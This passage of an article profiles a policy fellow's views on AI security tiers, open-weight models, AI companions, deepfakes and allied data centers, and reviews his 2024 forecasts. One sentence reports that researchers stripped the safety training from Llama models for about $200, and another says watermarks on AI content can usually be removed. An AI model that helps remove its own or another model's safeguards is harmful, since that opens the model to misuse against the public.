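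### Security that tightens with capability

Whitaker told the Center for AI Policy that security should be proportional to the harm an AI system could do. Requirements would start with the Playbook's NIST standard, then rise to the kind of security military contractors use for advanced weapons and nuclear submarines, and then to something like the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. He said even that would not be enough for AGI, because Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. He would accept looser rules if AI progressed more slowly than he expected. He understood from security experts that imposing the strictest requirements at once was neither feasible nor desirable.

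This gradual approach spares companies the expense of guarding harmless models as heavily as nuclear submarines. It works better against the theft of weights than against the theft of algorithmic secrets, which Whitaker considers more important. Researchers often discover a method on a small or weak model and later use it to train a stronger one. If security depends on what current models can do, a spy could steal the method while protection is still light. Companies would therefore have to protect promising research well before any model based on it became dangerous. Whitaker would bar lab employees who know such secrets from taking jobs at enterprises linked to a hostile state, but that would not stop a spy who still works at the lab.

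He applied the same principle to open models. He thought it was fine for Meta to publish its Llama models, because they posed no serious risk and had no substantial defense uses. He knew their safeguards were flimsy, and told City Journal that researchers had removed the safety training from Llama models for about $200. He judged a model by how much help it could give once the safeguards were gone. He expected even keen supporters of open release to change their minds if a future model became comparable to a weapon of mass destruction, just as keen supporters of gun rights do not ask for nuclear bombs to be distributed freely.

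Nobody can take back a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them, so the government would have to recognize the danger before release. Because Whitaker expected it to be slow to notice, he wanted the export powers in place early. The government would also need staff who could judge the test results. When Kraus asked which hiring programs would work best, Whitaker favored fellowships like those of TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices. He said higher salaries were necessary but not enough, because applicants find government hiring opaque, while a technology company may answer them within weeks. He had no particular number of programs in mind, and wanted the government to try several and see which brought in useful expertise.

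### AI companions and deepfakes

Whitaker was much more relaxed about chatbots that act as friends, partners or therapists. Kraus suggested that AI girlfriends and machines that read bedtime stories to children could take over basic human roles. Whitaker compared such fears to how people in 1990 might have reacted to hearing that pinball fans would one day discuss the game with thousands of strangers on the internet. Some would have found this dystopian and others wonderful. He preferred to let consumers find out which uses were good for them, and to let families and friends develop their own customs, such as keeping phones away from the dinner table.

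Whitaker told the Center for AI Policy that the government should do nothing about AI companions for now. He said existing licensing rules could guide the use of AI for medical and legal advice, and states could reasonably differ in what else they allowed. He would support preventive measures if it looked as though everyone would be addicted to AI companions within five years and stop talking to one another.

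The argument from consumer choice is weaker for children, whom Whitaker mentioned only as listeners to bedtime stories. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a companion service, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A year later California passed a law requiring companion services to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the companion is not human. A state law fits Whitaker's preference for local variation, although California acted sooner than he had thought necessary.

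He was also fairly calm about deepfakes in politics, and told McGillis that the 2024 campaigns had produced some great memes. He still stood by the Playbook's disclosure rule. He saw no good solution to hostile foreigners using deepfakes to spread lies. AI companies were working on hidden marks to identify AI-made images and text, but he thought determined people could nearly always remove them. He expected the public to learn to distrust video and audio, as many people had learned to distrust what they read online.

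### Data centers among allies

Kraus's last question was about the role of American allies. Whitaker said that most of the important talent and companies were in the United States and Britain, but that he wanted data centers throughout the Western alliance. He thought that if AI agents became widely available, each country should be able to run them on servers within its own borders. He blamed the lack of construction in Europe partly on climate commitments and other EU regulations. He wanted allies to speed up permits and produce more energy of every kind, even from coal.

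These views are compatible with his opposition to building in the Gulf, where he objected to partners with links to China. But they complicate the case for training models in the United States. More sites in more countries would give spies and saboteurs more targets, and each government would have its own security rules. One solution would be to train the most sensitive models in the United States and let allies host only systems already cleared for export. Whitaker did not explicitly propose this in the Center for AI Policy interview, although he spoke of allies using agents and did not mention training.

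### Forecasts from August 2024

At the end of the August interview, Whitaker told City Journal that within one to two years AI systems would be able to use the applications and browser on a person's computer. He predicted that they would do the work of a bright 25-year-old personal assistant who earned $70,000 a year. Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer two months later, and OpenAI followed in January 2025. The early versions performed poorly. Anthropic's scored 14.9 percent on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks on which people score about 72 percent. By early 2026, within Whitaker's two-year limit, the best models had reached the human score on a revised version of the test. He had also expected users to be able to ask for a program and get it back within a few hours, and coding agents were doing this by 2025.

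Another forecast has held up less well. Whitaker expected the differences between the labs' models to become much larger within a generation or two because the labs had stopped publishing most of their research. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still taking turns at the top of the rankings. Either their secrets leak or their researchers keep finding similar methods independently. Better security would reduce leaks, but it can't stop a rival from making the same discovery, so guarding algorithmic secrets may hold China back less than the Playbook assumes.

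### Present roles

In July 2026, the Manhattan Institute still listed Whitaker as a fellow covering emerging technology and AI. In November 2024, Kraus said on the Center for AI Policy podcast that Whitaker was also chief operating officer of an AI investment fund in the Bay Area, but did not name the fund or say when Whitaker had joined it. The institute's biography does not mention the post, and it is unclear whether he still holds it.
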